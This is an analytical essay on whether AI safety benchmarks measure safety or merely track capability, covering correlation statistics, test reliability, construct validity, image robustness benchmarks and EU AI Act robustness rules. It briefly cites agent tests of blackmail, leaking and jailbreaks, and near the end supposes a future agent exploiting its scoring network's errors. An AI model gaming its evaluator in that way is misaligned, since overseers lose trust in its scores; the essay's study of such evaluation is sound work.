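The agent audit in *Safety, or Just Capability?* shows how much a correlation can change when researchers add models. Among the first nine models, specificity on R-Judge (the share of safe records that a model labels safe) had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU. That is higher than the average correlation of 0.675 between the capability tests of 2024, so specificity looked like another capability test. With 20 models, the correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.16.

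The apparent trade-off between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm was just as unstable, since it disappeared when the panel grew from seven models to eighteen. When the researchers drew seven of the eighteen at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

The main panel of 2024 had 26 chat models, which is better but still small. Fisher's approximation shows how much chance could contribute. It converts an observed correlation $r$ to

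$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

adds and subtracts $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ models, and converts the two ends back. For rank correlations the resulting interval is slightly too narrow.

| Observed correlation | 95% interval, 26 independent models | 95% interval, 13 independent models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 0.01 to 0.68 | −0.19 to 0.78 |
| 0.70 | 0.43 to 0.86 | 0.24 to 0.90 |
| 0.85 | 0.69 to 0.93 | 0.56 to 0.95 |

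The last column accounts for models from one family sharing data and training methods, which means 26 related models provide less information than 26 unrelated ones. Thirteen is an invented figure. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models and accounted for this by resampling whole families instead of single models.

Ren and colleagues call a correlation low if it is below 0.40. Even if the 26 models were independent, an observed correlation would have to exceed about 0.68 for its whole confidence interval to lie above that limit, and be about 0.01 or less for the whole interval to lie below it. Fifteen of the twenty language tests fall clearly on one side or the other. The remaining five (AdvGLUE, AdvGLUE++, Chatbot Arena, Discrim-Eval and CrowS-Pairs) could belong on either. "Around half" is therefore a reasonable rough summary, but the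 classification of individual tests is less certain.

More models would not solve every problem with the panel. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the forum post that accompanied the 2024 paper, objected that the correlations mostly reflect how AI has developed so far. Newer models are more capable and have probably also had more safety training, so the two scores could rise together even if neither affects the other. If developers started to remove hazardous knowledge from their strongest models, the negative correlation on WMDP would turn positive without any change to the test. The commenter added that somebody could deliberately lower a benchmark's correlation by adding more safety-trained models to the panel.

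One of the paper's co-authors largely agreed, replying that the correlations are not causal, depend on the models and capability tests, and may not persist in later models. The co-author defended them as a practical starting point for finding out which safety problems will remain as models grow, and said the method makes most sense within one class of models trained with the same mix of techniques, or even within one family.

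The agent audit calculated correlations with capability separately for six developers with at least four models each. They were positive for some developers and negative for others, and averaged −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. These averages are rough because each developer had few models, but the results don't suggest that each test has a single correlation with capability that holds across developers.

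The spread of the panel also matters, and one can calculate how much. If a safety score has a correlation $r$ with capability on a broad panel, then among models with only a fraction $k$ of the panel's spread in capability the same straight-line relation gives

$$r' = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+k^2r^2}} .$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $k = 0.25$, $r'$ is 0.46. The 2024 panel runs from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B. A customer choosing between a few leading models faces a much narrower range of capability, where the benchmark may separate models that capability tests rank about equally.

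### A low correlation can come from a bad test

Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation does not vouch for a benchmark. One reason is noise. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models. If $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the two tests, random error shrinks the true correlation to

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y} .$$

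Suppose a safety test has a true correlation of 0.9 with capability. If the capability score has a reliability of 0.9 and the safety score has a reliability of 0.2, the observed correlation is about 0.38. The safety test would then count as distinct from capability, although it is mostly a noisy measure of capability.

A test that is too easy can have a reliability as low as 0.2. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HELM Safety, a public leaderboard with results for 81 models. On three of its four sets of harmful prompts, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and nearly every model passed nearly every item. Suppose such a test has 100 prompts and the models' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 1.3 points around 93%. Chance adds a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, so only about a fifth of the variance in scores comes from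 real differences between models.

The way researchers run a test can also add noise. Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with HELM's on 14 benchmarks. On ten of them, the average rank correlation was 0.74. On the other four, where a model's free-form answer must match a label exactly, it was 0.25, probably because the teams prompted the models differently. These numbers are crude because the teams had only three models in common.

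Noise does not explain every low correlation, however. The agent audit split the items of each test into random halves and checked how well the halves agreed. After correction for the halves' shorter length, reliability was at least 0.96 for R-Judge, InjecAgent, AgentHarm and both capability tests, but only 0.70 for the blackmail and leaking scenarios. Correcting for this lower reliability would change their correlation with capability from −0.44 to about −0.54, which does not change the interpretation. The audit ran each model only once, so this check cannot detect variation between repeated runs.

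*PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety scores and a popular measure of general language ability, and concludes that more capable models are not inherently safer. That may well be right, but a noisy test would also produce a low correlation.

Random error typically lowers correlations, so it cannot plausibly explain a very high one, such as the 0.979 between ImageNet-A and ImageNet.

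### What the test measures

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. Stewart and colleagues use a strict definition by Borsboom and colleagues, under which a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores. This definition allows the attribute to rise with something else. Schoolchildren's reading scores rise steeply with age, for example, but a reading test still measures reading.

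A high correlation therefore has at least two possible explanations. The safety property itself may improve with capability, or the test may measure capability instead of that property. TruthfulQA scores, for instance, could rise with capability because more capable models are more truthful, or because the test mostly checks whether a model knows which common beliefs are false rather than whether it would tell a user so.

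A high correlation could mean that the safety property improves by itself, in which case researchers can leave it alone, or that the benchmark misses the property, in which case they need a better one. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* acknowledges in a footnote that a highly correlated benchmark might fail to capture the safety property and how it could diverge from capability.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found what they call a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure, which can make a test miss its target. A set of prompts stands in for an abstract idea such as fairness, and a numerical score then stands in for the model's behaviour on those prompts. A correlation with capability could enter at either stage. They also found that 68% of the benchmarks use isolated single-turn exchanges and 89%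 use fixed data, though they treat these figures as indicative because they come from manual coding.

Comparing a benchmark with other tests of the same property is more informative than looking at its correlation with capability alone. Desai and colleagues made this comparison for 48 benchmarks, after dropping eight that were saturated or sensitive to answer format. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each claims to measure and tested whether rankings agreed better within groups than across them.

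Their results partly support Ren and colleagues. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other, although some of the correlations with capability, such as those for privacy, were strongly negative. Accuracy on BBQ, the bias test, had an average correlation with the reasoning tests that was 0.15 higher than with the other bias tests (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). OR-Bench, which tests whether a model refuses harmless requests, correlated far more closely with other tests of over-refusal than with any capability test. The findings held for models from before and after October 2024.

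They also found that a shared answer format had twice the weight of a shared concept (0.275 against 0.138) in predicting how strongly two benchmarks correlate. A refusal benchmark with multiple-choice questions behaved more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with free answers. This could inflate some of the 2024 correlations, because most of the tests in the capabilities score are multiple choice, as are GPQA and the version of TruthfulQA used there. Answer format can't be the whole explanation, since MT-Bench, where a language model grades free answers, still had a correlation of 0.787.

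Another problem arises when a score mixes several properties. Stewart and colleagues tested whether one underlying ability to refuse harmful requests could explain which HarmBench items each of the 81 models passed. They fitted statistical models to part of the data and used them to predict the rest. The best single-ability statistical model had a prediction error of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for one with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text.

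A low correlation with capability can hide two strong ones. If half of a score correlates at 0.7 with capability, the other half at −0.7, and both halves vary equally, the total has a correlation of zero. This could affect the jailbreak results of 2024, because all three jailbreak sets used HarmBench's list of harmful behaviours. Stewart and colleagues did not correlate the parts with capability, so for HarmBench this is only a possibility.

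### Changing one model

The correlation compares different models, but most safety methods change a single model, and the correlation may not predict the effect of such a change. On ImageNet-A, the correlation is 0.979, yet CLIP lost accuracy when OpenAI's researchers fitted its last layer to ImageNet labels.

Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, ran a similar comparison on language models. They placed a description such as "extremely careless" before each question and measured how five models' answers changed. With GPT-4.1, both MMLU and safety scores moved. With some other models, MMLU barely changed, but safety scores that normally correlate with capability shifted measurably. Fitz and colleagues present this as a challenge to the 2024 paper, although Stephen Fitz and Steven Basart worked on both.

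The experiment shows that something besides capability can move these scores, but it is weaker evidence that the scores measure safety. The clearest effect came from prompts that told a model to be unreliable, and a drop in accuracy on ETHICS may only mean that the model was imitating a careless test-taker. On WMDP, Ren and colleagues count wrong answers as safe, so lower accuracy would even be an improvement. The experiment also leaves open whether larger models will score higher anyway.

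Ren and colleagues accept that some correlated metrics are useful when the model is held fixed, but they expect researchers to stop holding it fixed once a score becomes popular. Winogender, a bias test with a capability correlation of 0.756, was published with a warning that a good score does not prove an absence of bias. Ren and colleagues doubt that such warnings have much effect.

This is a fair point about incentives, but they support it with only a few cases and mention a counterexample, research on detecting unfamiliar inputs, where it is common to hold the model constant. The reply also concerns how people will use a benchmark, not what it measures. Finding out whether a particular method made a model safer still requires applying it to a fixed model and measuring safety and capability before and after.

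### Better with scale but not good enough

A correlation does not contain the size of an improvement. If ten models have safety scores between 50% and 52%, in the same order as their capability, the rank correlation is 1 and the best model still fails almost half the time. A commenter on the forum post made a related point about the paper's use of "slope". The slope of a fitted line is

$$b = r\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{safety}}}{\sigma_{\text{capability}}},$$

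so beyond the correlation it depends only on how widely the two scores vary. One of the co-authors agreed that the variation in safety scores would have been a more natural way to put the argument. If safety scores barely differ between weak and strong models, a targeted method will usually stand out, and the benchmark is harder to misuse even at a high correlation.

An image classifier's accuracy under distribution shift can rise predictably with its ImageNet accuracy and still be far below an acceptable level. On the probit line that Baek and colleagues fitted for ImageNet-V2, a network would need about 99.7% accuracy on ImageNet to reach 99% on ImageNet-V2. The strongest networks in the LAION-C comparison had about 90% on ImageNet. The 99.7% figure is only a rough estimate, because it extends the line well beyond the data.

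Agents may be in a similar position. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model development, with moderate gains on one set of tasks and almost none on another. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it consistently. Models trained to reason were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

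An acceptable score also depends on how often the dangerous case occurs. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Their example, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. By their formula, that is about one unrefused request in 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. (Their table gives a smaller figure for sexual content, which does not follow from the formula.)

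The severity of failures matters too, and only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish degrees of it. If a stronger model fails half as often but each failure does three times as much damage, the expected harm is 50% higher even though the model's safety score looks better.

Ren and colleagues can still advise safety researchers to leave problems that shrink with scale to the people who build larger models. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* adds that if AI systems begin to automate AI research, the computing budget for safety may be small, and nobody should use it for goals that amount to making models smarter.

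This advice is persuasive for properties that improve quickly. For the others, one needs to know how fast the property improves, what level is acceptable and when people will deploy the systems, none of which the correlation shows. The correlation can also change. The forum post notes that TruthfulQA seemed less correlated with scale among weaker models, and predicts the same change for sycophancy. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, would shift some effort toward well-documented problems that safety evaluation tends to neglect, such as distribution shift, and want evaluators to treat these as safety concerns. They put only five of the 210 benchmarks in this category.

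### The form of the inference that survives

The argument is strongest as a claim about evidence. If larger models routinely score higher on a safety benchmark, a company's new and larger model will probably score higher whether or not the company did any safety work, so the higher score is little evidence that it did. This is true even if the benchmark is a valid test of a safety property, so the charge of safetywashing does not require showing that the test measures only capability. It does require data from enough models comparable to the new one.

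A safety score adds information beyond capability only to the extent that it differs from the score capability predicts. If both scores are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 and the rank correlation $r$ is treated as an ordinary correlation, a model one unit above average in capability has an expected safety score $r$ units above average. Models typically deviate from their expected scores by $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is 0.6 for a correlation of 0.8 and about 0.2 for ImageNet-A's correlation of 0.979.

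Suppose a method raises a model's safety score by half a standard deviation and leaves its capability unchanged. At a correlation of 0.8, this gain is smaller than the typical deviation from the score that capability predicts, so it would be hard to tell from ordinary variation. At 0.979, it is about two and a half times the typical deviation. A very high correlation makes a real gain easier to detect if someone subtracts the predicted score, as effective robustness does for image classifiers. Readers can't do this when developers publish only the raw safety score.

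## Should robustness to corruptions and natural adversarial images count as safety progress?

Whether a higher robustness score counts as safety progress depends on what somebody wants to conclude from it. The word "count" runs together at least three questions:

- Does the higher robustness make a deployed system less likely to cause harm?
- Does the research add safety beyond what larger models would have brought anyway?
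- May a developer cite the score as evidence of safety?

Better robustness can make a system safer without any safety research. If a carmaker replaces the classifier that reads road signs with a larger one that makes fewer mistakes in snow, passengers are probably safer. But the carmaker would mislead people by presenting the new score as the result of a safety programme.

### The case for leaving these benchmarks to capability researchers

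The 2024 critique is mainly about research and evidence, and it is most convincing for ImageNet-A. That benchmark was hard because its pictures were chosen from those that one particular network got wrong. Much of the difficulty went away as researchers built better networks for ordinary reasons. Taori and colleagues describe a similar history for Swag, a test of common-sense reasoning whose makers also filtered out the questions that existing models got right. When Swag appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later BERT, a general-purpose language model, scored 86%.

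Ren and colleagues connect such cases to the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different names. If robustness to natural adversarial images is largely another name for accuracy, safety researchers have a good reason to work on something else, because companies already spend far more than they do on the same goal.

The argument carries over less easily to corruptions, for which the critique gives no figure and some of which do not follow ordinary accuracy.

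### The case for judging the method

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) ask researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capability. Suppose two methods raise a model's score on a safety metric, but one also makes the model more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this extra capability a "capabilities externality". They prefer the method without it because its effect on overall safety is clearer.

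Their reason is that a more intelligent model may avoid accidents more easily, but people can also direct it to do more damage. They compare this with the old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues, since a person can be knowledgeable and quick-witted without being honest or kind.

This standard applies to methods, while Ren and colleagues' correlation applies to benchmarks, so the two can lead to different conclusions. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, the task of flagging unfamiliar inputs. Among ordinary ImageNet classifiers, the more accurate ones are also better at it. Yet some methods improve anomaly detection without substantially raising accuracy, and these improve the balance between safety and capabilities. By the same reasoning, a method that raised a network's ImageNet-A score but not its ImageNet accuracy would meet the standard, even though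 the benchmark correlates almost perfectly with accuracy.

The worry that capability raises misuse risk is weaker for a narrow classifier than for a general model. Making a network better at finding tumours does not make it better at anything dangerous. The evidence for the worry comes mostly from language models, which contain more knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as they improve.

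But image recognition can also be misused. Taori and colleagues write that more reliable machine learning could enable widespread surveillance and autonomous weapons. Robustness adds to this risk as much as accuracy does, because a drone that recognises people in fog is more dangerous than one that fails in fog. A method can therefore improve the balance between robustness and accuracy and still make misuse easier.

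### The case for reliability

On the reliability view, a failure in fog or on an odd picture harms people whatever its cause. A pedestrian is hurt just as badly when the network missed them because it was inaccurate in general. If larger networks fail less often, then using them is a safety measure, even if their builders had other goals.

Hendrycks and Mazeika give this view a simple framework, borrowed from risk analysis:

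$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}.$$

The multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact. Fog is a hazard, the hours a car drives in fog are the exposure, and the classifier's tendency to fail in fog is the vulnerability, which robustness research lowers.

There are documented failures, but the evidence of harm is thin. Taori and colleagues mention researchers who tried to deploy a network that detects diabetes from pictures of the retina, and they quote a report on the attempt that says a laboratory test of accuracy "goes only so far". They also cite a finding that chest X-ray classifiers are brittle even when no known difference between the data sources explains it. Neither example includes a count of injured patients. The tissue-slide experiments on Camelyon17 give a more precise measure of the problem. Some models with 95% accuracy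 at their training hospitals were close to guessing at a new one, so a hospital that relied on the 95% figure would put patients at risk.

Yu and colleagues side with the reliability view, asking safety evaluators to adopt well-known machine-learning problems. They cite CARNOVEL, a benchmark in which a driving model's failure to generalise counts as critical to safety, though others might call it a performance limit.

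The view has two weaknesses. The first is that exposure can rise when vulnerability falls. Suppose a sign reader misreads 20% of signs in fog, and drivers leave it on in one foggy hour out of ten. If a better version misreads only 10%, but drivers trust it enough to leave it on in four foggy hours out of ten, the number of misread signs doubles. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss a similar objection to safety work in general, that it creates a false sense of security and leads companies to deploy sooner. They accept that the field should guard against this.

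The second is that a score on a benchmark is a long way from the reliability that safety engineers ask for. A convenient unit is the number of nines. If a system succeeds with probability $p$, it has

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

nines of reliability, so 90% is one nine and 99.9% is three. ResNet-50's average accuracy of about 39% on ImageNet-C is 0.2 nines. A network with 60% would have 0.4, although the gain of 21 points looks large on a leaderboard. Not every wrong label is dangerous, of course, and confusing two breeds of dog rarely hurts anybody. But that is a further reason to doubt that ImageNet-C measures harm directly.

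Hendrycks and Mazeika would probably not count this second weakness against robustness research. They argue that accidents in complex systems have many interacting causes, and that it is too simple to demand a direct link between a piece of research and a prevented failure. Research can also help by making a safety feature cheaper or by giving engineers better tests.

### What European law requires

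The EU AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment.

Article 15 supports the reliability view in one important respect. It makes no exception for failures that a more capable model would avoid, and it does not prevent a provider from meeting the duty with a larger model. It therefore bears on whether a system is safe enough to use, not on whether any research deserves credit.

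The article covers corruptions and attacks in different paragraphs. Under one, systems should be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Another, on cybersecurity, lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers should address where appropriate. ImageNet-C is closer to the first and PGD to the second. It is less clear whether snow on a lens counts as a fault or inconsistency in the environment. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

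Article 15 gives little support for any particular score. It specifies no benchmark and only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers must declare a system's accuracy and accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, but the paragraph requiring this does not mention robustness. The article also allows providers to achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. A system can therefore be robust even if its classifier is not, for example by handing poor images to a person.

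These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products (Annex I). Under the earlier schedule, all rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the schedule and gives late technical standards as one reason. Under the regulation, a system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

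The same regulation narrows the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether some systems are high-risk. A component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, so convenience features and performance optimisation do not qualify. The same classifier, with the same ImageNet-C score, could therefore be a safety component in one product but not in another.

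Cars, the usual example in arguments about robustness to fog, are a special case under the EU AI Act. When the Act was still a proposal, Conventus Law explained that its high-risk rules would not apply directly to automated vehicles. Several of its requirements would apply to them later, through the EU's separate approval rules for motor vehicles.

### Four kinds of gain

The three questions are easier to answer for a particular result than for robustness in general.

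| Gain | Less harm in use? | More than scaling would bring? | Fair to cite as evidence of safety? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A larger model scores higher on ImageNet-C | Probably, if people use it in the same way | No | As evidence of reliability under these corruptions, but not of safety work |
| Augmentation raises the ImageNet-C score at equal clean accuracy | Yes, where real damage resembles the damage the method covers | Probably, if the gain persists in larger models | Yes, for the corruptions tested |
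| Adversarial training improves accuracy under PGD and lowers clean accuracy | Only where attacks are common or costly | Yes | Yes, for attacks of the tested kind and strength |
| More diverse training data raises effective robustness | Yes, for the kinds of picture it adds | Mostly no, unless somebody collects data on particular hazards | Only if the developer also describes the training data |

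Adversarial training adds the most beyond what scaling provides, but it can increase errors in everyday use. Larger models and broader data tend to reduce those errors, but companies would probably pursue scale and broader data anyway.

In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, ResNet-50 had a lower mean corruption error than the smaller ResNet-18, but not a lower relative one. It made fewer mistakes on corrupted images because it was more accurate overall, which still benefits people who rely on the classifier.

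Larger networks can also improve on the relative measure, which adjusts for accuracy, as ResNeXt-101 did over ResNeXt-50. That improvement would count as robustness even though it came with scale. Only adjusting for scale therefore shows whether research has added something that would not have happened by default.

A developer can truthfully report that the larger model makes fewer errors under 15 kinds of image corruption, and a buyer of inspection cameras needs that information. Ren and colleagues' rule against claiming improved safety without differential progress seems too strict if "safety" means the reliability of a product. The rule is right for claims about a company's safety research, since the score does not support those claims.

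Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard works well when augmentation makes a network more robust to corruptions without changing its accuracy on clean images, the usual sign of general capability in this field.

How much training on corrupted images helps in use depends on how closely those corruptions match the ones the model meets there. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to corruptions transferred little to new photographs. They worried that readers would take this as a reason to stop research on corruptions, which they said matter in their own right. A method that handles sensor noise can help a factory camera even if it doesn't help with new kinds of photograph.

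An experiment on one network size can't show whether the gain from augmentation exceeds what scaling would bring. Suppose augmentation raises a small network's accuracy on corrupted images from 40% to 47%, and a larger network scores 60% without augmentation. If the larger network scores 66% with augmentation, the method still helps. If it scores 60.5%, scaling has made the method nearly redundant.

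A robustness score is fair evidence if the developer says which corruptions the training included. A network trained on simulated snow should do well on simulated snow, but that shows little about how it handles corruptions nobody anticipated.

**Adversarial training.** A network that resists attacks usually gives up some accuracy on clean pictures, so whether it does less harm depends on how often somebody attacks it. Let $q$ be the share of pictures that an attacker has altered, and let an error on an altered picture cost $w$ times as much as an ordinary error. If adversarial training costs $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ points of clean accuracy and gains $\Delta_{\text{attack}}$ points under attack, it reduces the total cost of errors when

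$$w\,q\,\Delta_{\text{attack}} > (1-q)\,\Delta_{\text{clean}} .$$

The robust CIFAR-10 networks of 2021 classify about 91% of clean pictures and 65% of attacked pictures correctly. An ordinary network classifies 98% of clean pictures correctly but no attacked ones. The robust networks therefore lose 7 points on clean pictures and gain 65 under attack. If all errors are equally bad, they are better only when attackers alter more than about 10% of the pictures. If an error under attack is ten times as bad, the threshold is about 1%.

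A hospital that reads its own slides may never reach either threshold, but a large platform's filter for banned images easily could, since people have reasons to evade it. The calculation slightly understates the benefit of adversarial training because it keeps $q$ fixed. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that removing vulnerabilities makes attacks harder, so attackers are less likely to try.

The case that this research adds something beyond scaling is stronger than for the other three gains, because networks without adversarial training still fail almost completely under such attacks, however accurate they are on clean images. Ren and colleagues also list an argument about future AI agents, which may be guided by neural networks that score their actions. An agent searching for high scores could find the scoring network's errors, much as PGD finds a classifier's. They list the opposing claim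 that a superintelligent system would not be fooled by tiny pixel changes, so scaling will solve the problem. They present both as verbal arguments that cannot replace measurement.

A developer can cite accuracy under PGD as evidence that a network resists attacks of that kind and strength. But it is weak evidence of robustness to fog, and a network that resists pixel attacks may do worse on natural photographs. Article 15 requires appropriate levels of both accuracy and cybersecurity and gives no rule for exchanging one for the other.

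Training on extra, more diverse data brought only small gains on most natural shifts in Taori and colleagues' study. CLIP models, which were trained on captioned web images, later made much larger gains on sketches and other renditions.

People who use such a model benefit when their pictures resemble the added data, but the gain is harder to credit to safety research. Companies collect web data to build more capable models, and Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves list pre-training among the capability techniques that happen to improve robustness.

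The answer would be different if someone collected pictures of rare dangers, such as overturned lorries or half-covered stop signs. These pictures would probably not improve ImageNet accuracy much, but they could help a driving system a lot.

Effective robustness is poor evidence of safety progress unless the developer describes the training data. CLIP's advantage over ImageNet networks nearly disappeared when Shi and colleagues also controlled for accuracy on data like CLIP's training data. Training data from the web may also contain the test images. Yu and colleagues list such contamination among the machine-learning problems that should be treated as safety concerns.

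### What a paper must report

Taori and colleagues observe that papers typically support a robustness method by showing higher accuracy on a robustness test, which is not enough information to judge the gain.

How impressive a network's accuracy under distribution shift is depends on its accuracy on clean images. A rough line through AlexNet and ResNet-50 on probit axes predicts about 39% on ImageNet-C's corruptions for a network with 76% on clean images, and about 57% for one with 88%. A score of 60% would be 21 points above expectation for the first network and 3 points above for the second. Papers should report both accuracies for each test set or corruption, because an average can hide a loss on one corruption if the network gains on another.

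A method should be tested by comparing the same model with and without it, using the same design, data and length of training for both. Otherwise, a gain from a better training recipe may be mistaken for an effect of the method. Such gains can be large. A ResNet-50 with a modern recipe reaches about 81% on ImageNet, compared with 76% for the version that many older papers use as their baseline. Running the comparison on a small and a large network would also show whether the method's effect shrinks with scale.

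Effective robustness is a model's distance from a fitted line, so readers need to know which models the line was fitted to, on what scale, and how closely those models follow it. Taori and colleagues warn that for shifts outside their study, the baseline may follow a different trend or depend on factors besides ordinary accuracy, such as the network's design.

The choice of models also determines what the result shows. A line fitted to networks trained only on ImageNet shows whether a model is more robust than its accuracy would predict. To show that a method adds to current practice, researchers need a line fitted to current models, including those with web-scale training, because a method could be well above the first line and exactly on the second.

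Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report single numbers without confidence intervals. Taori and colleagues, by contrast, gave 99.5% intervals for each accuracy and a confidence region for the fitted line, computed from 1,000 random resamples. The size of the test set alone can matter, because the 95% margin of error for an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent images is roughly $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.

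| Test set | Pictures | Margin at 70% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | ±0.9 points |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | ±1.0 points |
| YTBB-Robust (video frames) | 2,530 | ±1.8 points |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust (video frames) | 1,109 | ±2.7 points |

EfficientNet-L2, one of the most robust networks in Taori and colleagues' study, had an effective robustness of 1.1 points on ImageNet-V2, 2.4 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 on YTBB-Robust. Only the last figure is clearly larger than its margin of error, and the margins don't include uncertainty in the fitted line.

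Comparing a model with and without a method is more precise, because both versions see the same pictures. Let $b$ be the share of pictures that only the new version gets right and $c$ the share that only the old one gets right. The standard error of the gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}} .$$

With $b = 5\%$, $c = 3\%$ and 10,000 images, the gain is 2 percentage points, with a margin of ±0.6. Treating the two accuracies as independent would widen the margin to about ±1.3.

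These formulas account only for the choice of test pictures. Two training runs of the same recipe can also give different results, so researchers should train each version several times and report the spread. ImageNet-C's 3.75 million pictures are 75 altered copies of each of 50,000 photographs, so a margin of error that treats them all as independent will be far too small. Researchers should resample whole photographs with all their copies.
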